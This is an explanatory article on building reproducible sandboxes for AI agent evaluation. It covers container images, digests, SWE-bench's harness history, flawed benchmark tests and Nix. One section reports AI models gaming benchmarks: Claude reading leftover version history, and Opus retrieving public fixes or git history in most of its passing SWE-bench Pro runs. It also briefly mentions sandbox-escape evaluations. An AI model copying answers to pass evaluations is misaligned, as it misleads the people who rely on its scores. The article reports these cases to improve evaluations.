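# Reproducible sandboxes for AI evaluation and red-team environments

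## What an evaluation sandbox is and what it means to reproduce one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and operate other programs. Developers, researchers and government institutes test agents by giving them tasks, such as fixing a bug, booking a flight on a mock airline system or breaking into a deliberately weakened server. Testers usually run these tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds the files, programs and network connections for the task and keeps the agent's commands from affecting anything else.

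Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, trace the word "sandbox" to computer security, where sandboxing means running an untrusted program with limited privileges and limited access to files and networks. In AI testing, the sandbox also affects the measurement. If two agents take the same test on computers with different libraries or amounts of memory, those differences may cause part of the gap between their scores. A sandbox is reproducible if a team can recreate it, next month or in another laboratory, closely enough for the scores to remain comparable.

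### One test from start to score

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. Automated tests check whether a proposed fix works. One report asks for a way to loop directly over the pages produced by the Paginator, a component of the web framework Django that splits a long list into pages.

The evaluation harness is the program that gives the model its task, passes its commands to the sandbox, and records and scores the result. It starts by creating a sandbox containing Django's source code as it stood before the repair and sending the model the report. The model replies with a command, perhaps a search for the word "Paginator". The harness executes the command in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model replies with another command. Once the model edits a file, the sandbox differs from the one the harness created. When the model stops,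 the harness runs the tests on the edited code, records a pass or a fail, and deletes the sandbox. A run is one such attempt, from the creation of the sandbox to the score. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration* points out that the sandbox has to keep running until grading is over, because the tests run inside the environment that the model changed.

The model runs outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, also runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request. This makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the evaluation harness. It also means that even a perfect copy of the sandbox doesn't include the model's own computation.

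Grading a written answer requires a question, an answer and a key, but an agent's closing message is weaker evidence that it completed its task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that reports success. The grader should check the database for a reservation instead of relying on the agent's report. An agent's input also includes more than the question. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) counts the initial state of the environment as part of the input, along with the task description and the tools. A stray file in the starting directory therefore changes the input, and the effect can grow during the run because the model reads the output of each command before choosing the next.

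Singh and colleagues give a formal version, writing a sandbox as

$$S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).$$

In the Django test, *U* is the system under test (the model and its tools) and *E* is its environment (the source code and the command line). *B* is the boundary, *C* is the variables the testers control, such as memory, and *M* is the monitoring. *I* covers interventions such as stopping or resetting a run, *A* is the evidence left afterwards, and *R* is the residual risk. The notation is useful because it makes clear that nobody can repeat the test later unless *A* includes the values of *C*.

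### Containers, virtual machines and images

Most sandboxes are containers. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares its host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2017) describes containers as operating-system virtualization combined with the packaging of application software. In an example from Docker's *What is a container*, one project can use version 22 of the Node.js software in its container while another uses an older version in a second container, and neither affects the other.

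A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that boots its own complete operating system, so a Linux server can host a Windows desktop for an agent to operate. Booting a full system takes time and memory. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts fast. The paper *Firecracker* reports that the microVM software of that name takes less than 125 milliseconds to reach application code and uses less than 5 MB of extra memory. This makes it practical to give each agent its own microVM, which is how Docker runs coding agents, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. The choice between a container and a virtual machine affects repeatability as well as security, because the same container may run on different kernels on different hosts, whereas a virtual machine brings its own.

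An image is a stored file system from which containers or virtual machines start. A harness can start hundreds of containers from one Django image, and if an agent deletes a file in one container, the file remains in the others. People usually refer to an image by a tag, a readable label such as `python:3.12-bookworm`. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect documentation, warns that a tag can point to a different image after the publisher releases an update. A digest, which is a hash of the image's contents, identifies exactly one version.

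A snapshot is a saved state of a machine's disk, sometimes with its memory. A harness that starts from an image must launch the database and log the customer in before each run. A snapshot that includes memory restores the machine with the database running and the customer logged in. *What Is a Firecracker microVM?* notes that Firecracker can make such snapshots by writing a running machine's memory and device state to disk.

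### Installation steps and desired results

The traditional way to prepare a computer is a script of installation steps:

```
apt-get update
apt-get install -y python3 python3-pip
pip install numpy
```

The result depends on the machine's starting state and on the date. The last line fetches whatever version of the numpy library the package index offers that day. If the connection drops after the second line, the machine is left half-built, and a second attempt starts from a different state than the first.

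A declarative specification is a file that sets out what an environment must contain and leaves the steps to a tool. Here is one for Docker Compose, a program that creates containers from such files:

```
services:
  default:
    image: python:3.12-bookworm@sha256:<digest>
    cpus: 2.0
    mem_limit: 4gb
    network_mode: none
```

The file specifies an exact image, two processors, 4 GB of memory and no network, and Compose sets up the container to match. The format alone does not make the result precise, because Compose fills in whatever the file leaves out. Without the digest, the result would depend on the date as much as the script's does. Without the last line, the container would have outbound internet access, which is Compose's default. AISI tells users who write their own file to include that line unless the evaluation needs a network.

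Infrastructure as code applies the same discipline to everything around the container. Teams describe machines, networks and settings in version-controlled files, and tools create them from those files. If somebody raises the memory limit from 4 GB to 8 GB, the history shows the line, the person and the date, so anyone comparing scores from before and after can find the change. An environment drifts when it increasingly differs from its specification. For example, an engineer might log in to a test server and upgrade a library by hand to fix a failing task, without updating the file. The task then runs on that server but fails on the next one built from the file, and the history has no record of the upgrade. Teams can avoid this problem by correcting the file, deleting the server and creating a new one from the file.

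### Three standards of reproducibility

People who call a sandbox reproducible may mean that a rebuild produces identical files, that every run starts from an equivalent state, or that repeated testing produces the same distribution of scores.

Identical files are the easiest to check. Two builds either have the same digest or they do not.

Two starting states can be equivalent without being identical byte for byte, since a different timestamp in a log rarely matters. But besides files, they must match in running services, user accounts, and free memory, and neither can contain anything left over from earlier runs. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts at the same task. Even a perfectly reproduced image doesn't prevent this if the harness reuses the container.

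The third standard concerns a distribution because scores vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave the Django task twice to the same model with the same tools, at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The two attempts matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one began to "search" for the Paginator and the other to "check" the source code. The attempt that began with "search" looked in a single file and inserted its new method where it broke the program, while the other looked through a whole directory and solved the task. Across the full benchmark, with ten passes for each of twelve combinations of model, tools and temperature, the score of a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that this range applies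 to tasks and models of that class, not universally.

Some of this spread is what chance alone would produce. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an agent solves task $i$ in a given set-up. If the $N$ tasks succeed or fail independently, the expected score is the average of the $p_i$, and its standard deviation from one pass to the next is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

For 500 tasks, the standard deviation can reach 2.2 percentage points, when every $p_i$ is one half. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points. A set-up that meets the third standard leaves each $p_i$ unchanged. The average can stay the same even if individual $p_i$ change, because gains on some tasks can offset losses on others. One pass also gives little information about any single $p_i$. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet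 model attempted 87 tasks five times each and solved 24 at least once, but only 12 every time.

Identical files do not guarantee the same distribution of results. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each resulting program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They tested six pairings of agent and model, 52 times each, in containers with the same data, instructions, processors and memory. Re-running a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002 in the cases they checked, so the scoring was nearly exact. Scores for the same pairing varied about fifty times as much between runs, with a typical standard deviation of 0.0107. This was larger than the 0.0095 difference between the average scores of the best and worst pairings.

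The distribution of results can also shift, because the models ran on hosted services whose operators can change the build, load or routing at any time. The researchers fixed the model's name but had no record of which build they were using. When they deliberately moved three of the agents to a larger model from the same family, the average rose by 0.0091 on the same task and data, which gives a sense of how much a model change can matter. If a provider changed a build without notice, every digest in the sandbox would stay the same, so the digests would not reveal the change. Comparing one run from before the change with one from after could easily miss it too, since the smaller model did better than the larger one in 28 percent of single-run comparisons between the two.

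Checking the third standard takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point difference requires about 9 passes through the benchmark on each side. A one-point difference requires 36 passes, or 18,000 runs per side, whereas checking digests requires a single comparison. Few teams will do that many runs after every rebuild, so they have good reason to hold fixed whatever they can and record the rest.

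### What can vary

Four groups of things can change between two runs of the same test.

- Software: the operating system, the libraries, the task's own files, and also the harness and the grader. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed several faults and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools, the score was 95 percent. The two changes came together, so the figures do not show how much each contributed.
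- Machine resources: processors, memory, disk space, time limits, and the number of sandboxes competing for one host. Resource limits alone can change scores, as a later experiment by Anthropic shows. When one shortage of memory ends many runs, those runs are no longer independent, and the formula above understates the spread.
- Model inference: the version of the model, its settings and the hardware that runs it, which can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0.
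- Outside services: package indexes, websites and any other system that the test depends on and the testers do not control. A research task can acquire a new correct answer when a web page changes. Cutting the sandbox off from the network does not remove all of these, because some tools run outside it; AISI's documentation gives Inspect's web search as an example.

### How red-team environments differ

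A red team tests a system by attacking it, and in a red-team environment the agent is often the attacker. A coding test usually needs one container. An attack needs at least a machine to attack from and a machine to attack, which AISI's documentation calls "default" and "victim", and larger exercises need a whole network with the right addresses, accounts and traffic. The victim's weaknesses are deliberate, so a routine security update that would be harmless in most coding tests can make the task impossible. The sandbox may also have to withstand a deliberate attack. AISI runs some evaluations specifically to see whether an agent can escape, and it classifies isolation separately for the agent's tools, the host machine and the network. The network needs the most care. An internal network lets the two machines reach each other and nothing else. If its author leaves out the setting that makes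 it internal, the agent can still attack the victim and the grader can still award the points, but the attack can also reach other people's computers.

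## SWE-bench: from installation scripts to stored images

The Paginator task comes from SWE-bench. The benchmark began in 2023 with scripts that installed each project on the user's machine, and it now relies on container images. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 open-source Python projects. They kept 2,294 that resolved a reported problem, changed the project's tests and installed without errors. Each became a task, and the developer's tests grade the model's repair.

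Those tests run only if the project runs. Some of the tasks date from 2015, and their code needs versions of Python and of libraries that a current computer doesn't have.

### Installation by script

Jimenez and colleagues tried defining environments at several levels of detail. A separate environment for every task is the most likely to install fully, but somebody has to write each one by hand. A single environment per project is much less work, but it fails on older code, whose requirements differ from those of the latest version. They settled on one environment per release version, so all tasks from the same Django release share one. For each release, they worked out the Python version, libraries and installation command from the code and contributor guides, then created the environment with conda, a program that keeps separate Python installations in separate folders.

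SWE-bench checked each candidate task by installing the old code, running the tests, applying the developer's fix and running the tests again. It discarded the task if any step failed or if no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 of the 11,407 candidates.

Anyone who later scored a model repeated much of this procedure. The evaluation script restored the right commit (a saved version of the code, identified by a hash), activated the conda environment, ran the installation command, added the tests, applied the model's change and ran the tests. Jimenez and colleagues expected the steps before the model's change to work reliably because they had already checked them, but they had done so only with the machines and package versions they had at the time. They kept copies of all 12 repositories in case a project rewrote its history, but they didn't keep copies of the libraries.

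The scoring rules made this gap hard to see because a broken installation and a wrong answer produced the same score. A missing test counted as a failed test, and the model got zero for the task if the test command did not run.

In spring 2024, one user reported trouble with earlier Python versions in SWE-bench's public *Issues* list, and another reported that their environment had disappeared during an installation. The maintainers added explicit package versions that April, but results still varied with the user's platform and settings. In SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024), they called the conda approach "underspecified". A conda environment contains Python and its packages, but it runs on the host's operating system and often uses the host's compilers and system libraries, so two people could follow the same script and still test different software.

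### One task in three layers

In June 2024, the maintainers released a harness, built with help from OpenAI's Preparedness team, that creates a Docker image for each task. To check the images, they applied the developers' fixes and ran the tests. The fixes passed consistently on all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection, and on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks in the full benchmark. On the other five, a model could submit the developers' exact fix and still fail. No model takes part in this check, so any failure points to the environment or the tests.

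An image consists of layers, each of which records changes to the files below it. When a program in a container opens a file, Docker looks for the topmost layer that contains it, according to LogicStar, a software company that has worked on shrinking these images. The container adds a thin writable layer on top. When an agent edits a file from the image, Docker copies the file into that layer before changing it, so the image stays the same and the next container starts without the edit.

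SWE-bench builds its images in three stages: a base that all tasks share, an environment that many tasks share, and an instance for one task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on new models, went through these stages for Django task 13371. Each stage has a Dockerfile, a list of build instructions, and the table shows how much of the resulting image those instructions determine.

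| Layer | What the build adds | What the recipe fixes | What depends on the build date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ubuntu 22.04, system packages, conda | The version of the conda installer | The image behind the name `ubuntu:22.04` and the versions of the system packages |
| Environment | Python 3.6 and Django's libraries | The Python series, 3.6 | Library versions, under rules such as `asgiref >= 3.3.2` |
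| Instance | Django's source code | The exact commit, beginning 3a9f192b | Any further library that this commit needs |

The library versions can vary even though the source code is fixed exactly, because a rule such as `asgiref >= 3.3.2` accepts version 3.3.2 of the asgiref library or any later version. The same Dockerfile can therefore produce different images in March and October, just as an installation script can.

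This mattered because the 2024 harness built the images on each user's machine. By default it kept the base and environment images but rebuilt the instance images for every evaluation, since the maintainers estimated that storing every image would take about 2,000 GB. Builds also failed. Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*, an index of problem reports from open-source projects, lists SWE-bench entries from late 2024 about Matplotlib environments that would not build, a Sphinx dependency without a fixed version, and packages that their publishers had withdrawn.

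Epoch AI instead built the images once and published them, but its engineer first had to make them smaller. Each Django instance layer took up 330 MB, of which 291 MB was the project's version history, copied again for every task. Django's 850 tasks share only 12 environment images, so the engineer moved the copying step into the environment layer, which cut the instance layer to 40 MB. With similar changes elsewhere, the whole collection shrank from 684 GiB to 67 GiB. The 500 images of SWE-bench Verified fit in 30 GiB, and Epoch AI could run that benchmark in 62 to 73 minutes on a single large machine. At that size, a team can download the finished images instead of repeating the installation.

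### Tags and digests

Downloading a finished image helps only if everyone gets the same one. Images come from a registry, a server that maps each tag to a digest. The publisher can change this mapping, so the same tag can later lead to a different image. If Ubuntu's publishers upload a rebuilt version 22.04 under the same tag, every Dockerfile that starts from `ubuntu:22.04` gets a different base.

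A digest cannot move in this way. Docker hashes each layer, lists the hashes in a small file called a manifest together with the hash of the image's settings, and then hashes the manifest. In simplified form, for layers $L_1$ to $L_n$, settings $c$ and a hash function $H$, the digest is

$$d = H\big(H(L_1), \ldots, H(L_n), H(c)\big).$$

Changing one byte in a library changes the hash of its layer, which changes the manifest and the digest. A download by digest can fail if the registry has deleted the image, but Docker detects any contents that don't match the digest.

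Epoch AI's images have only the tag `latest`, so if Epoch AI ever uploads a corrected set, the same names will refer to different files. A team that wants to repeat its evaluation later should record the digests when it downloads the images and keep its own copies.

### A stored image is not a recipe

A digest in the base image's name fixes the build's starting point but doesn't make the build repeatable, because the next instruction may still download whatever packages are current. The finished image keeps every library at the version installed during the build, so a team can start it years later without contacting a package index.

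Problems arise when somebody needs to change the image, because Docker reuses the layers below an altered instruction but rebuilds that layer and all the layers above it. A small correction in the base can therefore bring new versions of everything in the environment. When Epoch AI built its collection, 4 of the 2,294 images failed to build. It also tried to build images for computers with ARM processors, which can't use the originals directly. It managed to build 1,819 of these but has not tested any of them.

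Epoch AI's engineer set a variable to 1, as current instructions recommend, to stop pip, Python's package installer, from saving downloaded files in the images. Some images then failed to build because conda had installed a different pip for each Python version, and the old pip versions crashed on that value. Those old versions accepted 0, which had the same effect. It took the engineer a day to find this out because the recipe didn't list the pip versions.

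A team can list the package versions in a stored image and use that list to start a better recipe. But the list doesn't show where each file came from or which commands produced it, and some of the packages may no longer be available. Rebuilding the same environment from scratch requires a recipe that identifies each input by its hash, as the package manager Nix does.

### Faults that repeat perfectly

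Even if every run starts from identical files, the tests may be wrong. The harness will then reject the same correct answer every time, and repeating the benchmark won't expose the fault because the results will be consistent.

OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, looking for vague reports, unfair tests and environments in which a correct fix might fail. This review produced the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop relying on that set as well, because models had been trained on material from the benchmark, a problem known as contamination.

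The tests were a separate problem. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had repeatedly failed over 64 runs, and had at least six engineers examine each. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article on the news site The Decoder, reports that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks where faults were likely and did not audit the other 362.

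OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a benchmark with longer tasks, 731 of them public. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these inside the task environments, where they could run the tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the 731. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

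The faults fall into four groups:

- tests that demand a particular implementation the task never mentions;
- task descriptions that leave out a requirement the tests enforce;
- tests that check too little, so that an incomplete repair passes;
- descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour.

Most of these problems make a capable model look worse, and OpenAI, which sells models, has an interest in finding them. But tests that check too little make models look better, and the engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

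The pass rate is hard to reconcile with the counts of broken tasks. A model that passes 80.3 percent of 731 tasks passes 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. On the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Weak tests account for about 69 tasks on that count, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with some other fault. A model may pass such tasks by guessing an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or because it saw the developer's repair in training or during the test.

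### Answers inside the sandbox

SWE-bench tasks come from problems that developers have already fixed, so the answers are public and may also be in the image. Epoch AI kept each project's version history in its images to match the original images. Its engineer pointed out that a model might recover commits from after the fix, for instance by switching to a later version tag, but thought this unlikely with the models of the time.

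More recent models also look up existing fixes. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had an agent read the records of 731 runs of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, without telling it which runs had passed. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Opus found the fix on the public web in 57 percent of runs and searched the project's git history for it in 9 percent. Of the runs that passed, 63 percent had retrieved the answer instead of working it out.

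Cursor then built a stricter harness. Before each run, it replaces the git history with a single commit, and it restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks network access except through a proxy that lets the agent download packages from approved registries. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

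Cursor sells Composer 2.5, so it has a commercial stake in comparisons between these models. It also promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative to public ones. However, Cursor's own model had the largest drop in the experiment, and Jain says that Cursor does not treat the standard score as reliable for Composer. Bjarnason and colleagues also found that single passes on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, which is much smaller than the drops of 14.1 and 20.7 points.

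The drops are an uncertain measure of how often models copied answers. An agent without web access also loses documentation and other help that a human programmer would use, so part of the drop may be unrelated to copying. The drops could also understate copying, because a model that copies a repair might have solved the task without it. If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1 percent, about 400 of them passed with a retrieved answer, yet the model had only about 100 fewer passes under the stricter harness. It could apparently solve most of those tasks without retrieving the answer. Jain adds that telling a model in the prompt to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer.

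The restrictions can also change which model scores higher, even when the tasks and tests stay the same. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in several programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2 percent in the standard harness and Opus 4.6 Max scored 76.3 percent. In the stricter harness, Composer scored 71.6 percent and Opus scored 76.1 percent.

In one Multilingual task, the agent had to fix a bug in jq, a program for processing data, that was reported in 2019. The source code was at the right commit, but the rest of the image was built after the jq developers had fixed the bug. The agent therefore couldn't reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, concluded that a fix already existed, and went looking for it.

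According to a footnote, SWE-bench's maintainers had since removed future commits from their images, but Cursor was using copies it had stored before the correction. Those copies were reproducible but still contained the answers. A team that pins its images by digest has to decide when to replace them, and to treat scores from before and after the replacement as results of two different tests.

### Agents that build the environments

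Jimenez and colleagues worked out their environments by hand, which is slow even for 12 projects. Researchers now give the job to an agent, which reads a project's files, tries installation commands in a container, and corrects them when something fails. The agent should produce a script or Dockerfile that works without it.

Repo2Run (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) writes Dockerfiles for Python projects. *Change2Task* (2026) describes it as developing the Dockerfile from the feedback that commands return. It saves a snapshot of the container for each command, so if one fails, it can return to the state just before and keep half-finished installations from affecting later steps. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of 86.0 percent for the full system, against 22.1 percent for a single attempt without corrections, and notes that the rollback itself improved the result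 by only 3.1 percent.

They explain the small gain with an attempt to install DataHub, a project that combines Java, Python and a web interface. At the seventh command, the agent successfully installed Node.js 17. That version came with a security library that no longer supported a function the web interface needed, but the failure only appeared at the fourteenth command. Going back one command leaves the wrong version of Node.js in place, while starting again also discards all the correct work.

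HerAgent, the system that Li and colleagues built, divides the installation into blocks by purpose, such as system packages, the language, the project's libraries and the test tools. Each block has its own check; for the test tools, it might be whether the test program can find the tests. When a block passes, HerAgent saves the container as a checkpoint. When one fails, it works through these steps:

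1. It tries a repair in the running container.
2. It writes a successful repair into the block's script.
3. It restores the checkpoint before the block and runs the corrected script from there.
4. If it can't repair the block, or the evidence points to an earlier one, it returns to the checkpoint before the block that caused the fault and continues from there.

For DataHub, HerAgent goes back to the block that installed Node.js and keeps the system packages. Once every block has passed, it runs the whole sequence again in a clean container and accepts the result only if that run also succeeds.

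| Set of projects | Earlier system | HerAgent, same model | HerAgent, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent-Bench (50) | ExecutionAgent, 66.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Repo2Run-Bench (420) | Repo2Run, 86.0% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| SetupBench (54) | OpenHands, 46.3% | 70.4% | 90.7% |
| Installamatic-Bench (40) | Installamatic, 52.0% | 85.0% | 92.5% |

In HerAgent's figures, a project counts as a success if any of three attempts worked. With the model used for the comparison with Repo2Run, the individual attempts succeeded on 56.9, 76.7 and 78.1 percent of projects. HerAgent's lead over Repo2Run is five projects out of 420, too few to show that blocks are better than single commands on that set. The earlier systems' figures also come from their own publications, which used different rules about repeated attempts.

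A comparison within HerAgent gives clearer evidence that keeping the script up to date accounts for a good part of its advantage. When Li and colleagues switched off the step that writes repairs back into the script, the final success rate on SetupBench with GPT-5.4 fell from 90.7 to 25.9 percent. The agent was still repairing its containers, but the scripts no longer matched them. When the researchers replaced the blocks with single commands and rollback, the rate was 53.7 percent. Single commands with repairs written back reached 77.8 percent.

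Other systems include a similar final test. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) introduces Graph2Env, which keeps a graph of the project's dependencies, turns it into a build script and runs that script in a fresh environment. For benchmarks, *RepoLaunch* (2026) also requires the environment to include a command for rebuilding the project, since the harness may need to recompile it after a model edits the code. The environment must also include a program that turns the test output into passes and failures.

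Rerunning the script in a clean container shows that it is complete on that day, but the script could download different package versions next year. Li and colleagues list changing packages and networks among the limits of their results. The standards for success are also modest. An environment passes Repo2Run-Bench if the test program can list the project's tests, even if none of them pass, and Installamatic-Bench requires one passing test. An environment that meets either standard could still fail SWE-bench's 2024 check of its images, which required the developer's repair to pass.

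## Nix: rebuilding an environment from its exact inputs

Nix, an open-source package manager, keeps package versions from changing between builds by requiring each recipe to identify its inputs exactly. Eelco Dolstra described the design in his doctoral thesis, *The Purely Functional Software Deployment Model* (2006).

### Hashing the inputs

Nix treats a package as a mathematical function of its inputs, so the same inputs should always give the same package. Each package has its own folder in `/nix/store`, and the folder's name starts with a hash of the build's inputs. For example, Hello, a program that prints a greeting, has the path `/nix/store/bwacc7a5c5n3…-hello-2.1.1`. The hash covers the source code, the build script, its settings, and every package the build uses, including the compiler and basic tools such as `cp`.

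Those packages have hashes too, so the calculation is recursive. In simplified form, for a package $p$ with source code $s$, build script $b$, settings $a$ and dependencies $d_1$ to $d_k$,

$$h(p) = H\big(s, b, a, h(d_1), \ldots, h(d_k)\big).$$

Dolstra illustrates this with the Firefox browser, which uses GTK, a library for drawing windows and buttons. The table shows what happens when GTK moves from version 2.2.4 to 2.4.13.

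| Item | Hash before | Hash after |
|---|---|---|
| GTK source code | acyn3qg8z5y4… | cak0k28vxcsh… |
| GTK | zmhd227j57rx… | j4v4n2an42jw… |
| Firefox 1.0 | mkmpxqr8d7f7… | r0ndfgl4w95m… |
| Glibc 2.3.5 (the C library) | 72by2iw5wd8i… | 72by2iw5wd8i… |

Firefox's source code is the same, but its hash changes because GTK's hash is one of its inputs. Glibc doesn't depend on GTK, so it keeps its hash. Nix puts the new Firefox in a new folder and leaves the old one alone. It also makes finished packages read-only, which guards against the manual upgrades that cause drift.

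The hash fully describes a build only if the build can't use anything the recipe leaves out. On an ordinary Linux machine, a program that needs the encryption library OpenSSL will compile if a copy is in a standard folder such as `/usr/lib`, even if the recipe doesn't list it. The same recipe fails on a machine without that copy. Nix keeps packages out of the standard folders and doesn't pass the user's search paths to the build, so the compiler finds OpenSSL only if the recipe lists it. If the recipe omits it, the build fails on every machine, so the author discovers the omission early.

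Nix calculates a store path from a build's recipe and inputs before the build starts, whereas an image digest is available only after the build finishes. Two machines with the same store path have used the same recipe and inputs, but their files may still differ if the build process varies.

### Nix and a Dockerfile compared

This short Dockerfile installs a system library and a Python library:

```
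FROM python:3.12-slim
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y libssl-dev
RUN pip install requests
```

The table compares what Docker does with this file and what Nix does with an equivalent recipe.

| Step | Docker | Nix |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Downloads the image that the tag points to today | Starts from packages with known store paths |
| System library | Installs the version that Debian's servers offer today | Uses the version in a chosen edition of the recipe collection |
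| Python library | Installs the latest version in the package index | Uses the recipe's version and checks the source code against a hash |
| Build | Allows network access and the use of anything in the image | Gives the build only the inputs that the recipe declares |
| Result | Calculates a digest from whatever the servers sent | Puts the package at the path it calculated beforehand |

Nixpkgs, a public git repository, holds the recipes for more than 80,000 packages. Choosing one commit fixes the recipe for every package, and a lock file can record that choice. Linux Pro Magazine's *Building reproducible development environments* explains that flakes, a newer format for Nix projects, come with a lock file. Without a lock file, a setting on the user's machine could change which recipes Nix reads.

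Other package managers, such as npm for JavaScript, also have lock files. But *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2024) points out that these are not enough for a project whose dependencies come from more than one ecosystem. For example, a lock file for Python packages usually doesn't specify the system's copy of OpenSSL.

Nix users rarely have to compile everything themselves. Before building a package, Nix looks up its store path in a binary cache, a server that holds prebuilt packages, and downloads the package if it is there.

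### How often old environments still build

The 2024 study tested whether old Nix recipes still produce the same builds. The researchers took 200 revisions of Nixpkgs from 2017 to 2023, containing about 7 million packages in total, and recalculated the store paths with Nix. The paths matched the original ones in 99.99 percent of cases, despite different hardware and versions of Nix. They then rebuilt the packages in the oldest revision, and all but nine of 14,461 succeeded. Three of the nine failed because their build scripts did not accept the newer operating system or kernel, and one failed because its tests relied on an expired security certificate.

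A larger study by the same researchers, *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), also compared the rebuilt files with the originals. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) repeated Docker image builds that had succeeded on GitHub in 2023. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) built Dockerfiles from 2,000 GitHub projects twice on the same platform, which left little time for package versions to change between builds.

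| Study | Sample | Time between builds | Builds that worked | Identical results among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malka and colleagues (2024), Nix | 14,461 packages | About 6 years | 99.94% | Not tested |
| Malka and colleagues (2025), Nix | 709,816 package builds | 1 to 7 years | Over 99% | 69–91%, except in June 2020 |
| Malka and colleagues (2026), Docker | 5,298 image builds | Under 2 years | 72% | None |
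| Solarin, Docker | 2,000 projects | Consecutive builds | 56% | 2.7%, or 21.3% with fixed timestamps |

The Nix and Docker percentages are not directly comparable. The Nix studies rebuilt one package at a time and took its source code and dependencies from the public cache, so they don't show that anyone could rebuild the whole collection if the cache disappeared. A Docker image also contains many packages, and a single difference in any of them changes the image's digest. If each of 100 packages had a 99 percent chance of being rebuilt identically, independently of the others, all 100 would match 37 percent of the time.

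Package versions are a better guide to whether an agent would face the same test. The 2026 study could compare versions in 1,096 pairs of old and rebuilt images, and only 70 pairs had the same version of every package. In half of the pairs, at least 22.6 percent of packages had changed version. If a Nix recipe still leads to the same store path, package versions can't change in this way, because the path depends on the exact dependencies.

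Following common advice for writing Dockerfiles, such as specifying package versions, helped only a little. Malka and colleagues found that how closely a Dockerfile followed this advice explained about 5 percent of the variation in whether builds still worked and 12 percent of the variation in how many packages changed version. They suspect that changes in base images and system package managers also played a part. Docker's official images did better than the rest, with 106 of 121 still building.

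The researchers also looked for the original images. The build logs gave locations for 3,620 of them, but 2,079 were no longer available.

### Why the same inputs can give different files

Many build tools write the current time into the files they create. When Solarin rebuilt an official image for the Go programming language from its published Dockerfile, three of the five layers matched the original. The other two differed in size by nine and two bytes because of timestamps and other metadata.

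Docker's build tool can set these timestamps to a fixed date, but other differences remain. Solarin analysed 954 comparisons after this change. Formatting or the order of files differed in 78 percent of them, which can happen when a program processes files in whatever order the disk lists them. System logs differed in 43 percent, caches and databases in 37 percent, and compiled programs in 20 percent.

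Nix also gives builds a fixed date, but some programs ignore it. In the 2025 study, 14.8 percent of the differing packages analysed contained the build date. Others recorded the number of processor cores, the kernel version or a unique identifier for the build. Together, these causes accounted for only 19.7 percent of the differing packages, so most of the differences remain unexplained.

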